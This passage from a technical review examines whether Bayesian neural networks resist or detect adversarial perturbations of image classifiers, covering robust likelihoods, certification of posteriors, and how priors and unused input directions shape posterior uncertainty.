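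Carlini and Wagner also recommend testing on more than MNIST, since several of the ten defences that looked good there were useless on CIFAR-10. They want researchers to report the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, preferably 1%. A detection score averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use because they reject half of all ordinary images. The scores of 72.8 from Smith and Gal and 60.2 from Feng and colleagues therefore don't show how many attacks a usable threshold would stop.

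## The view that robustness must be trained in or certified

The networks that Feng and colleagues broke had posteriors fitted to clean data. There is no particular reason to expect such a posterior to resist an attack, because the data support or count against a weight setting only through its predictions at the training inputs, not at points a small step away. Some researchers therefore want to include the adversary in the model before computing the posterior. Others want to prove, after training, that no perturbation within a given limit can succeed. Both approaches can also be applied to a single weight setting, so researchers have to ask in each case what the posterior adds.

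### An attacker inside the likelihood

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe the attacker with a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$, which they call an adversarial channel. It gives the probability that the attacker turns the clean input $x$ into $x'$, and it depends on the weights $w$ because the attacker may know them. The channel can be Gaussian noise, a gradient attack with noise added to its result, a mixture of several attacks, or a second network trained to fool the first.

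In what they call the proactive defence, the channel enters during training. The likelihood of a label becomes an average over the attacks that might have happened:

$$r_w(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x',w)\,p(x'\mid x,w)\,dx',\qquad p_R(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\prod_i r_w(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Prediction then works as in any Bayesian neural network, with the robust posterior $p_R$ in place of the ordinary one.

Suppose weight setting A gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on every clean training image and 0.02 after an attack, while setting B gives it 0.95 and 0.90. With 100 training images, the ordinary likelihood favours A by a factor of $(0.99/0.95)^{100}$, or about 62. If the channel attacks half of the images, the average probability of the true label is 0.505 under A and 0.925 under B, and the likelihood favours B by a factor of about $10^{26}$.

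A point estimate can use the same idea. Adversarial training, the standard defence for ordinary networks, attacks the training images as it goes and fits the weights to the attacked versions:

$$\min_w\sum_i\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}-\log p(y_i\mid x',w)$$

Arce and colleagues prove that adversarial training gives the MAP estimate of their model when the prior is flat and the channel always applies the worst perturbation. Their method instead uses a random attacker and a posterior over the weights, and either change could be responsible for an improvement over adversarial training.

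The worst-case channel doesn't fit properly into the probability model, because the attacker needs to know the label, which the model generates only after the attack. The worst-case probabilities of the different labels also no longer add up to 1. For setting A in a two-class problem, the true label has probability 0.02 and the other label at most 0.01, since it has only 0.01 on the clean image, so the total is at most 0.03. Strictly speaking, the result is a generalised or Gibbs posterior, in which a chosen loss replaces the negative log-likelihood. Arce and colleagues also get a Gibbs posterior in their experiments, because for convenience they average the log-probability over attacks instead of taking the log of the average. Training then penalises fragile settings more heavily. In the example, B's advantage per image rises from 0.61 to 1.88 nats.

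### Earlier adversarially trained BNNs

In 2018, Ye and Zhu tried to sample the weights and the attacked data in turn. The learner samples weights from a distribution that favours low loss on the attacked data, and the attacker samples data from one that favours high loss. Arce and colleagues show that no joint distribution has both as its conditionals, because the loss would have to enter it with a minus sign for the learner and a plus sign for the attacker. The sampler therefore doesn't sample from a posterior, though it may still be useful.

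Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced Adv-BNN, which fits a Gaussian variational posterior to images that PGD perturbs during training. They reported 14% higher accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training of a point estimate. Roland Zimmermann objected in a comment the same year that their attack did not account for the randomness of the weights. When he adjusted the attack to do so, he found no strong evidence that the Bayesian version was more robust. Both networks were trained against attacks, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the posterior.

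Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) blamed the posterior approximation instead. They argued that adversarial training tends to collapse a posterior with many modes onto one, and they used a method that pushes the sampled networks apart. They added a penalty that makes the network learn similar information from clean and attacked images. They reported gains of up to 20% over both adversarial training and Adv-BNN under PGD. The penalty is separate from averaging over weights, so the gain can't all be credited to a better posterior.

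### Guessing the clean input

Arce and colleagues also describe a reactive defence, which leaves training alone and acts when a suspicious input $x'$ arrives. It asks which clean inputs the attacker could have started from, and averages the predictions for those. With training images $x_i$ standing in for all clean inputs and $w_s$ for posterior samples, the prediction is

$$p(y\mid x',D)\approx\frac{\sum_s\sum_i p(y\mid x_i,w_s)\,p(x'\mid x_i,w_s)}{\sum_s\sum_i p(x'\mid x_i,w_s)}$$

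Suppose there is one network and two training images, a 3 and an 8, and the channel is four times as likely to produce $x'$ from the 3 as from the 8. The defence then weights the network's predictions on the two images by 0.8 and 0.2. If the network gives the label 3 a probability of 0.99 on the 3 and 0.01 on the 8, the defence gives that label a probability of $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.01\approx0.79$.

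With several networks sampled from the posterior, the formula also gives more weight to those under which an attack would be likely to produce the observed input. A point estimate can't do this because it supplies only one network. A version that needs less computation skips this step and weights all the sampled networks equally. Randomized smoothing, a well-known defence that averages one network's predictions over noisy copies of an input, is the special case with a point estimate, Gaussian noise and a uniform prior over clean inputs.

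Even with five weight samples and 100 training images, one MNIST prediction took 2,470 milliseconds instead of 1.6. The proactive defence roughly doubled the time per training step, to 4.7 milliseconds, but did not slow prediction.

### What the experiments compare

Arce and colleagues use variational BNNs on MNIST in their main experiments. The attack is 50 steps of PGD, with the perturbation limited to a Euclidean norm of 2.0, which would be 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. The loss in the last column is the average negative log-probability of the true label.

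| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 14.9 |
| Noisy one-step attack on half the images | 96 | 67 | 3.6 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 | 2.9 |
| Learned attacker on half the images | 96 | 60 | 4.6 |
| Reactive, networks reweighted | 89 | 81 | 4.1 |

The proactive defences do far better than adversarial training, but the third row differs from the second mainly in the Gaussian noise added to the attacked images. Arce and colleagues say in the main text that every model is a BNN, but in the appendix they call the adversarial training baseline a point estimate. If the main text is right, none of the jump from 14% to 67% comes from the posterior, and if the appendix is right, the noise and the posterior changed together. No run keeps the channel fixed and replaces the posterior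 with a single weight setting, so the experiments don't show how much the posterior contributes.

The baseline also did badly when trained against a many-step attack, keeping 15% accuracy at the same perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, where adversarial training worked properly, the gap was much smaller, with 79% for the mixture of attacks compared with 73%. With a deeper network, adversarial training reached only 41% on clean images, so that comparison is not very informative.

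The attack used by Arce and colleagues may also have been weak. The undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 44% accuracy after 50 steps of PGD and 45% after a single step, although the longer attack should be much stronger. Feng and colleagues reduced undefended BNNs to about 5% accuracy by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Such changes move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, which is within the limit of 2 used here. Unless the two groups scaled the pixels differently, Arce and colleagues' attack was well short of the worst case, and the accuracies of the defended networks are loose upper bounds on their worst-case accuracy. The attack on the reactive defence may have been weak too, since it failed to increase the prediction error on the wine-quality data, which was 1.11 without an attack and 1.07 after a one-step attack.

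They also tested selective prediction on a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing. The attack made digits look unfamiliar and clothing look familiar, and the classifier answered only for the half of the images where its predictions had the lowest entropy. The networks trained with the mixture of attacks or the learned attacker did better than the reactive defences at every attack strength. This is a useful test of rejection, but the attack raises entropy on the digits, whereas Feng and colleagues searched for wrong labels with low entropy.

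### A worst-case posterior for linear regression

The effect of a worst-case loss on a posterior is easiest to see in linear regression, where everything has a formula. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) keeps the posterior but assumes an attacker who always picks the worst perturbation. In the framework of Arce and colleagues, this is adversarial training with a distribution in place of the MAP estimate.

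A linear model predicts $w^\top x$. Moving the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\delta$ changes the prediction by at most $\delta\|w\|$, and the attacker achieves this by moving along $w$, in whichever direction increases the error. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the worst-case loss is therefore, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(|y_i-w^\top x_i|+\delta\|w\|\bigr)^2$$

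and the robust posterior is proportional to the prior times the exponential of minus this loss. The same approach works for logistic regression and other generalised linear models, where it is enough to check a shift of $\delta\|w\|$ in each direction.

Suppose there are 100 training points, $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.1$. Two weight vectors miss every training target by 0.5, but one has length 1 and the other has length 5 because of a large component in a direction in which the training inputs don't vary. The ordinary likelihood is the same for both, and a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10 favours the shorter one by a factor of only 1.13. Under the worst-case loss, the squared error per point is $0.6^2=0.36$ for the shorter vector and $1.0^2=1$ for the longer one. Over all 100 points, the losses differ by 32 nats, which makes the longer vector about $10^{14}$ times less plausible.

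Expanding the square gives a term $n\delta^2\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$, which acts like weight decay that grows with the amount of data. In the example, this term reduces the posterior standard deviation in the unobserved direction from 10 to below 1, so the robust posterior has less epistemic uncertainty there than the ordinary one. The robust posterior resists the attack because it has removed the fragile weight vectors, whereas the posterior on the spheres kept them and their predictions disagreed.

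Sabanayagam and colleagues found that their robust posterior was more robust than the ordinary posterior on real and synthetic data. This is expected from the formula, but a MAP estimate with the same loss would also reject the longer vector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using a posterior.

The posterior matters more for their guarantees, which come from PAC-Bayesian theory. This theory uses only the training data to bound the expected loss on new data for a predictor drawn from a distribution. They derive bounds for both posteriors, for ordinary loss and for loss under attack, and the attacker at test time may be stronger or weaker than the one assumed in training. The bounds apply to the average loss over future inputs, so they don't guarantee that a particular input is safe.

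### Two meanings of a safe Bayesian network

Certification answers that narrower question. It takes one input and proves that no perturbation of it within a limit can cause an error, whatever attack anyone invents later. For a point estimate the meaning is plain. For a posterior, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties. Let $T$ be the set of permitted inputs, such as all images within $\epsilon$ of a photograph in every pixel, and $S$ the set of safe outputs, such as those in which the true class comes first. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of the weight settings that are safe on all of $T$:

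$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\Pr_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\bigl(f_w(x)\in S\ \text{for all}\ x\in T\bigr)$$

Decision robustness requires the label chosen by the averaged prediction to be right everywhere in $T$.

Neither property implies the other. The two networks from the earlier gradient cancellation example, with logits $4+6x_2$ and $4-6x_2$, each fail somewhere between $x_2=-1$ and $x_2=1$, so their probabilistic robustness on that interval is zero, yet their average is right throughout. Conversely, suppose 90% of the posterior is safe but gives the true class a probability of only 0.51 at some point in $T$, and the remaining 10% gives it 0.01. The average is 0.46, so in a two-class problem the decision is wrong.

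Anyone who deploys the averaged classifier needs to measure decision robustness, because only that measure can account for cases where averaging corrects the errors of individual networks. Probabilistic robustness measures how common safe networks are under the posterior, so it would suit a system that draws one network at random.

### Bounding boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues sample a weight setting from the posterior and let each weight vary within an interval around its sampled value. They then propagate the weight intervals and the input intervals through the network together. At each layer, the product of a weight and an activation takes its smallest and largest values when both are at ends of their intervals. Adding up these extremes and those of the biases gives an interval for each unit, and an increasing activation function such as the ReLU can be applied to its two ends.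 A tighter but slower version replaces the constant bounds with linear ones.

At the end there is an interval for every output. If it lies entirely inside $S$, every network in the box is safe on all of $T$, and the box's posterior mass counts towards a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. Boxes in which every network is unsafe give an upper bound in the same way. For the averaged decision, let $J_1,J_2,\dots$ be boxes that don't overlap. The true class $c$ then has an averaged probability of at least

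$$\sum_i P(J_i)\,\min_{x\in T,\;w\in J_i}p(c\mid x,w)$$

where the posterior mass outside the boxes counts as zero. With boxes of mass 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and worst-case probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the bound is 0.67, which certifies the label.

Certifying a posterior is harder than certifying a point estimate. If an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the weight is exactly 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the weight can be anything from 1.8 to 2.2, the product ranges from 1.62 to 2.42, which is twice as wide, and the bounds become looser with each layer. Wicker and colleagues describe this looseness as the main limitation of their approach.

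Gaussian processes avoid the problem because they have no weights to enclose in a box. Their posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, and with an RBF kernel each value depends only on the distance from $x$ to a training point. The box $T$ limits how small or large that distance can be, and adding up the resulting limits on each term bounds the mean on all of $T$. Researchers have developed certificates of this general kind for Gaussian process regression and classification, but a later version of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues) explains that these certificates don't carry over directly to BNNs.

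### What has been certified

In their largest study, Wicker and colleagues examined a system of 40 small BNNs that advise an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. They divided the system's input space into 1.8 million boxes. They report a probabilistic robustness above 0.98 on 74% of the boxes, below 0.05 on 21%, and neither on the rest. The system was 92% accurate, so its advice was right but not robust in roughly 18% of cases.

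These figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described. The networks had variational posteriors with independent weights, so the mass of a box is the product of one probability per weight. Wicker and colleagues used five boxes per certificate, each extending 2.5 standard deviations in both directions. Such a box holds at most 98.76% of the mass for one weight, but these networks have roughly 5,000 weights, so it holds at most $0.9876^{5000}$, or about $10^{-27}$, of the total mass, and five boxes can't add up to 0.98. For a single box to hold 0.98, it would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations in each direction. Perhaps the stated margins are in other units, or the code computes something other than the formula. Until this is resolved, all their certificates for variational networks are in doubt.

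HMC networks don't have this problem. The certificate treats the sampled networks as the whole posterior, so each sample is a zero-width box and these boxes together hold all the mass. The guarantee therefore covers the ensemble that would be deployed, but not the exact posterior. On the collision-avoidance task, the certified bounds on the averaged decision were higher for HMC than for variational inference.

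On images, the results depended almost entirely on how the network was trained. Wicker and colleagues compared the ordinary likelihood with a robust one that includes worst-case bounds on the network's output. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden units trained with the ordinary likelihood, they could certify only low values of $P_{\text{safe}}$, even at a perturbation of 0.001 per pixel. With the robust likelihood, they obtained useful bounds at 0.1. In the earlier version, the certified probability of the true class for a somewhat larger robustly trained network stayed above one half on average up to 0.075.

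Wicker and colleagues trained a convolutional BNN to tell two kinds of traffic sign apart. It was 98% accurate after ordinary training, but they could certify nothing. With robust training, its accuracy fell to 72%, and they could certify 53.8% of 250 test images against changes of 2/255. In the later version, a three-class network reached 96% accuracy, but its guarantees were useful only for changes up to about 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step. For chest X-rays, the bounds weakened as the resolution increased, though they still had some value at 128 by 128 pixels.

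None of these experiments certifies a point estimate trained with the same robust loss. Wicker and colleagues say their MNIST result is on par with those from verifying deterministic networks, where about 70% of images are robust to a perturbation of 0.05. But their result is an average probability and the 70% is a share of images, so comparing them doesn't show whether the posterior helped.

### Certified uncertainty

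The same methods can prove that a network stays uncertain. If the upper bound on every class probability is below a threshold throughout $T$, no permitted perturbation can produce a confident answer. Defences based on flagging inputs have lacked this kind of guarantee.

On the two-class traffic sign network, Wicker and colleagues certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise, with a threshold of 0.55 and perturbations of 2/255. In the later version, they conclude that a posterior may be provably uncertain on noise and still offer no such guarantee for more structured unfamiliar inputs. The data show a less sharp contrast between noise and structured images. In the earlier experiment they also certified uncertainty for eight of ten nonsense traffic signs and nine of ten foreign ones, and an MNIST network was certifiably uncertain about pictures of clothing up to a perturbation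 of 0.06, with a threshold of 0.4. An X-ray network, however, was certifiably uncertain about many more handwritten digits than pictures of clothing at very small perturbations. Results for one kind of unfamiliar image evidently don't predict results for another, and sets of ten are too small to show how often certification fails on structured images.

The noise result is also narrower than it sounds. Kristiadi and colleagues' attack drove their Bayesian CIFAR-10 networks to more than 99% confidence on noise images when it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is 38 times the distance certified here. A network that is only 72% accurate on two classes may also have low confidence on most inputs.

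A point estimate could receive the same certificate. Its class probabilities can also be bounded from above over a region, and these bounds are easier to compute because the weights are fixed. A certificate that the averaged probability stays below 0.55 doesn't show whether the plausible networks disagree or each make an uncertain prediction. Certifying epistemic uncertainty would require a lower bound on the mutual information throughout $T$, and the mutual information is zero for a point estimate.

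## First point of dispute: does the posterior vary in the directions an attacker uses?

Averaging over a posterior can expose an attack only if plausible weight settings disagree about the attacked input. The probit approximation from the last-layer Laplace method divides the mean logit $m$ by $\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v}$, where $v$ is the posterior variance of the logit, and converts the result to a probability. If an attack raises the wrong class's mean logit to 4, a MAP estimate gives that class a probability of 0.98. The posterior average is also 0.98 if the plausible logits have a standard deviation of 0.5, but it falls to 0.81 if the standard deviation is 4 and to 0.65 if it is 10. As long as $m$ is below about 1.4 standard deviations, the wrong class's average probability can't be much above 0.9, however large $m$ is. The attacker therefore needs a direction that raises the mean logit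 a lot while keeping the plausible logits close together.

### How tightly the data fix each direction

In linear regression, the width of the posterior has an exact formula. Let the output be $w^\top x$ plus noise of variance $s^2$, give every weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the $n$ training inputs, stacked in a matrix $X$, have mean zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, give the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ for this model. With the prior above it satisfies

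$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{s^2}X^\top X+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}I$$

Now take a principal component of the data, a unit vector $u$ along which the inputs have variance $\lambda$. Then $X^\top Xu=n\lambda u$, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ multiplies $u$ by $n\lambda/s^2+1/\sigma^2$. The posterior variance of the weight along $u$ is the inverse of that number:

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{n\lambda}{s^2}+\dfrac{1}{\sigma^2}}$$

The table gives the posterior standard deviation for $s=1$ and $\sigma=10$.

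| Data variance λ | 10,000 training points | 1,000,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 7.1 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

In directions where the data vary, more data shrink the posterior towards its mode, and the Bayesian average becomes the same as the MAP prediction. The posterior stays at the prior in directions where the data never vary, even with a million points.

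A posterior helps most between these extremes. If the true weight is drawn from the prior, the ratio of a typical MAP weight to the posterior standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{n\lambda}/s$. With 10,000 points this ratio is 1 at $\lambda=0.000001$, so moving the input along that direction shifts the mean logit and spreads the plausible logits by similar amounts. At $\lambda=0.0001$ the ratio is 10, and the posterior average is as confident as the MAP estimate. That confidence would be justified if the linear model were correct, because the data have determined the weight. But when a model misclassifies an altered photograph that still shows a cat, the model itself is wrong, and uncertainty about its weights need not reflect that.

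The formula holds approximately for neural networks. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) linearises a network with one hidden layer and derives a shrinkage factor for each direction in weight space. For a plain Gaussian prior, this factor times $\sigma^2$ is the posterior variance in the Laplace approximation. In a classifier, a training point whose label gets probability $p$ affects the posterior variance as much as a regression point with noise variance $1/(p(1-p))$. This noise variance is 4 at $p=0.5$ and about 101 at $p=0.99$, so points that the classifier already fits confidently do little to narrow the posterior.

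### A hundred pixels that are always black

Suppose 100 pixels are zero in every training image, as happens near the edges of MNIST images. Their weights have no effect on the likelihood, so a MAP estimate sets these weights to zero, where the prior is highest. The posterior for each of these weights is the same as its prior, with a standard deviation of 10.

At test time, somebody raises each of these pixels by 0.3. The MAP estimate's logit for the true class stays at 4, a probability of 0.98. Under the posterior, each pixel adds $0.3w_i$ to the logit, with a variance of $0.09\times100=9$, so all 100 together add a variance of 900, or a standard deviation of 30. Ignoring all other posterior variance, $z$ is $4/\sqrt{1+353}=0.21$ and the averaged probability is 0.55. The predictive entropy is 0.69 nats, of which about 0.64 are mutual information, so either measure flags an input that the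 MAP estimate classified correctly.

The effect depends on the size of the change. If each pixel rises by only 0.03, the average is 0.87, and at 0.003 it is back to 0.98. The label stays correct throughout because the random weights are as often positive as negative, the same symmetry that cancels off-manifold gradients. These pixels therefore don't help an attacker cause a confident error in a linear model, but an attacker can easily use them to make the classifier refuse an ordinary image.

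Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not be highly uncertain about an image that is still clearly recognisable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) considers almost the same case, in which an input variable is constant in training but varies at test time, and concludes that uncertainty *should* rise. The training data cannot settle this because they don't show what happens when the input changes. People know that specks in the margin don't change a digit, but if the constant input were a patient's potassium level, a new value might well change the diagnosis.

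Slavutsky and Blei propose a prior that depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. They approximate the resulting posterior with a network trained on small resampled data sets that imitate shifts. They justify this partly by saying that, in the classical model, a new input does not change the posterior and so does not affect predictive uncertainty. The posterior indeed stays the same, but predictive uncertainty can still change. In the pixel example, the prediction becomes far more uncertain because the new input multiplies weights that the data left free. Their objection to distance as a measure of uncertainty is better. A one-variable classifier trained only near its decision boundary can safely classify distant points, whereas one trained only at the two extremes is unreliable in the middle. A prior that depends on the input also gives an attacker, who chooses the input,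 some control over the prior.

### Bayesian networks on corrupted images

In the linear example, the posterior's extra variance affects only the confidence, but in a network with hidden layers it can also change the label. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is −1 under the MAP estimate outputs zero. If the unused weights add random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 to this input, the unit's average output across the posterior is 0.76, and the later layers receive signals that they never received in training.

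Izmailov and colleagues proved that the effect also occurs without black pixels if the training inputs all lie on a flat surface in the input space. The first-layer weights orthogonal to that surface keep their prior distribution in the posterior, while the MAP estimate sets them to zero. The proof rotates the inputs until the unused direction becomes a single input that is always zero. The rotation does not change a Gaussian prior with equal variance in all directions, so the argument for a black pixel applies. Convolutional layers have a similar weakness if the small image patches they process lie on a flat surface.

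They then sampled MNIST networks with HMC and examined the first-layer weights. The samples almost exactly matched the prior along principal components where the images hardly vary, as the variance formula predicts, while the MAP weights there were close to zero. Noise along the 50 components with the least variance hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP estimate. Noise along the 50 with the most variance affected both about equally.

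The table shows the accuracy of their fully connected MNIST networks, in per cent.

| Test images | MAP | Variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

A larger network, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, showed the same reversal. The HMC average was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate on clean images, but on the most heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate. Too few posterior samples can't explain such gaps, because on the brightened digits HMC's accuracy rose only from 22.3% with 100 samples to 23.4% with 1,200.

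Small training sets had a similar effect, since there are many directions along which a handful of images don't vary. With 50 training digits, the MAP network was 66.4% accurate and the HMC network 53.4%, but with 1,000 digits both were about 90% accurate.

These corruptions are not attacks, and Izmailov and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations are generally much smaller. Their results still show that a posterior can be wide in directions unrelated to the label. A detector based on this width would flag some attacks, but also many noisy but readable images, as in Gal and Smith's test with noisy digits.

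### A trained network is not quite a MAP estimate

The MAP estimate in these arguments ignores unused directions completely. Ordinary training may not get that far. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose training inputs leave $\ell$ of $d$ input directions unused. As in the SGD networks of Bortolussi and colleagues, the weights along those directions keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at an input, then with high probability the slope of the output in the unused directions is at least

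$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the units active and half the directions unused, the lower bound on the slope is 0.35. If the slope stayed constant along the step, a step of length at most 11 would cancel an output of 4. For comparison, an input with 784 values of size 1 has length 28. Melamed and colleagues also proved, under further conditions, that moving any input on the data's surface in one fixed direction can flip its label.

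Weight decay slowly removes the leftover weights by multiplying them by $(1-\eta\lambda_w)$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_w$ is the decay strength. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda_w=0.0005$, 61% of each weight remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000.

Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay still classified corrupted digits fairly well, because their weights had started near zero. This is compatible with the result of Melamed and colleagues, because an attacker can align a perturbation with the weights left over from initialization. In 392 unused directions, such a perturbation moves the output about 20 times as far as typical random noise of the same length, so robustness to noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attack.

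These leftover random weights also affect experiments that compare a BNN with "standard training". The BNN can do better merely because the standard network wasn't trained long enough with weight decay to remove them.

### Which directions attacks use

Stutz and colleagues offer the best-known evidence that attacks leave the data manifold. They attacked networks trained on synthetic letters and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. For EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. On both datasets, the attacked image was about as far from the manifold as it was from the original image.

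This is weaker evidence than it looks. A random perturbation in 784 dimensions has only about 6% of its squared length in a 50-dimensional space, so it would also appear to leave the manifold almost at right angles. The synthetic letters have the same problem, since the researchers varied only a letter's position, shape and angle when they searched for the nearest manifold point. The measurement shows that attacks don't follow the manifold, but not that they pick directions in which the posterior is wide.

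A direction can have one of those two properties without the other because a manifold can bend. A direction that leaves the manifold at one image may run along it at another, and for a linear model $\lambda$ measures variation over the whole training set. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If we scale the pixels to an average variance of 1, the other 2,856 directions have an average variance of about 0.054. With 50,000 training images, $s=1$ and $\sigma=10$, the posterior standard deviation at that variance is 0.02. Even if every training point has a noise variance of 101, it is only 0.19. This is a rough guide, because some directions have far less variance than the average and a deep network has many more weights than a linear model. It does suggest that a linear classifier trained on photographs has few directions as unconstrained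 as those in the black margin of MNIST.

Stutz and colleagues also claim that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization". They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, then attacked each one with attacks confined to the manifold and with PGD attacks that could leave it and change each pixel by up to 0.3. On the synthetic letters and EMNIST, the confined attacks succeeded less often as test error fell. This relationship was weaker on Fashion MNIST, where their generative model approximated the manifold less well. The PGD attacks succeeded about equally often at every level of test error, except against networks with adversarial training.

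This pattern resembles the two consequences of the variance formula. More data reduce errors in directions where the data vary but give no information about the other directions. But an unconstrained attack may also succeed by exploiting patterns in the data, and more data would narrow the posterior over those patterns.

The claim about the manifold is partly true by definition, since any input that the data distribution can produce and the network gets wrong is a generalisation error. The claim is useful in practice only when the test error is large enough to measure, and on the concentric spheres it was too small. The posterior helped there because the training set was small. With enough data, the same posterior would have narrowed around a correct answer, and no alarm would have been needed.

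### What a different prior changes

If the posterior's width in unused directions comes from the prior, the obvious fix is to change the prior. Izmailov and colleagues proposed EmpCov, a Gaussian prior on the first-layer weights with covariance $\alpha C+\varepsilon I$, where $C$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\varepsilon$ is small. Its variance along a principal component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $\alpha\lambda+\varepsilon$, so the prior is wide only where the data vary. In the example with 100 black pixels, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 cuts the standard deviation those pixels add to the logit from 30 to 0.03, and the averaged probability returns to 0.98.

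For a convolutional network on MNIST, the EmpCov prior raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with brightness and fog, which raise the average pixel value. When every pixel shifts by the same amount, a convolutional filter's output shifts in proportion to the sum of its weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a second prior that pulls this sum towards zero, which greatly improved accuracy on both brightness and fog.

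EmpCov reduced accuracy when the training digits were marked with ten pixels that revealed the class and the test digits were unmarked. The fully connected network was 87.0% accurate under EmpCov, compared with 90.8% under the ordinary Gaussian prior. The marked pixels varied a lot in training, and EmpCov allows large weights on such pixels even when they are misleading.

EmpCov makes attacks harder to detect because it improves accuracy by removing the disagreement that would have flagged an input off the manifold. Slavutsky and Blei want more uncertainty in the same situation. A defence that tries to label attacked inputs correctly therefore needs the opposite prior in the unused directions from one that tries to detect them. The symmetric prior on the spheres avoided this conflict because it encoded a fact about the task.

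In *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) tested a simpler change. They gave all weights the same prior variance and tried four values for it. They fitted small variational networks to 5,000 MNIST digits and attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.1.

| Prior variance | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Loss under attack |
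|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.5 | 23.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 94.8 | 30.9 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 93.3 | 20.5 | 18.5 |

With the narrowest prior, the network gave every image the same answer, and its loss was 2.3, the same as for uniform guessing among ten classes. Among the networks that learned the task, a narrower prior made errors less confident but not consistently rarer. On Fashion MNIST, accuracy under attack stayed between 6% and 9% regardless of the variance. Because the prior was equally wide in all directions, the experiment can't show whether fitting the prior to the data would help.

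Arnstad and colleagues tried priors that favour sparse networks. Each hidden unit gets a fixed budget of variance, which a Dirichlet distribution splits into random shares among the incoming weights. Most weights end up near zero and a few can be large. They used a form of HMC to sample networks with 16 hidden units that classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. Then they attacked the networks with FGSM and counted a case as safe if no network changed its label and as unsafe if all of them did. Under a Gaussian prior, 58.3% of cases were safe and 14.7% unsafe. Under the best of the new priors, the figures were 76.1% and 2.9%.

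This is the clearest sign that the choice of prior can affect robustness, but the test was weak. It used only FGSM on just 114 test cases, and it attacked the networks one by one instead of their average. The comparison also included no MAP estimate, and a point estimate that penalised the same weights might have gained as much robustness.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), however, found in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that accuracy and calibration hardly depended on whether the prior was Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy or Student-t. They tested these priors on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 with several practical approximations to the posterior. The four priors differ mainly in how often they allow a very large weight, and all treat every input direction alike. Izmailov and colleagues had similarly found that Laplace and Student-t priors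 did not fix the weakness to Gaussian noise, whereas EmpCov, which distinguishes between directions, helped. The shape of the prior's tails thus seems to matter less for robustness than how the prior treats different directions, though Cheng and colleagues measured only ordinary performance.

### A measurement that would settle it

Researchers could resolve much of this dispute by measuring, for every successful attack, how far the logit's posterior mean favours the wrong class and how large its posterior standard deviation is. If the mean divided by the standard deviation always stayed below about 1.4, the predicted probability of the wrong class could never be much above 0.9, and a confidence threshold would catch the errors. If the ratio were often 5 or 10, that would mean the posterior is narrow in the directions attackers use.

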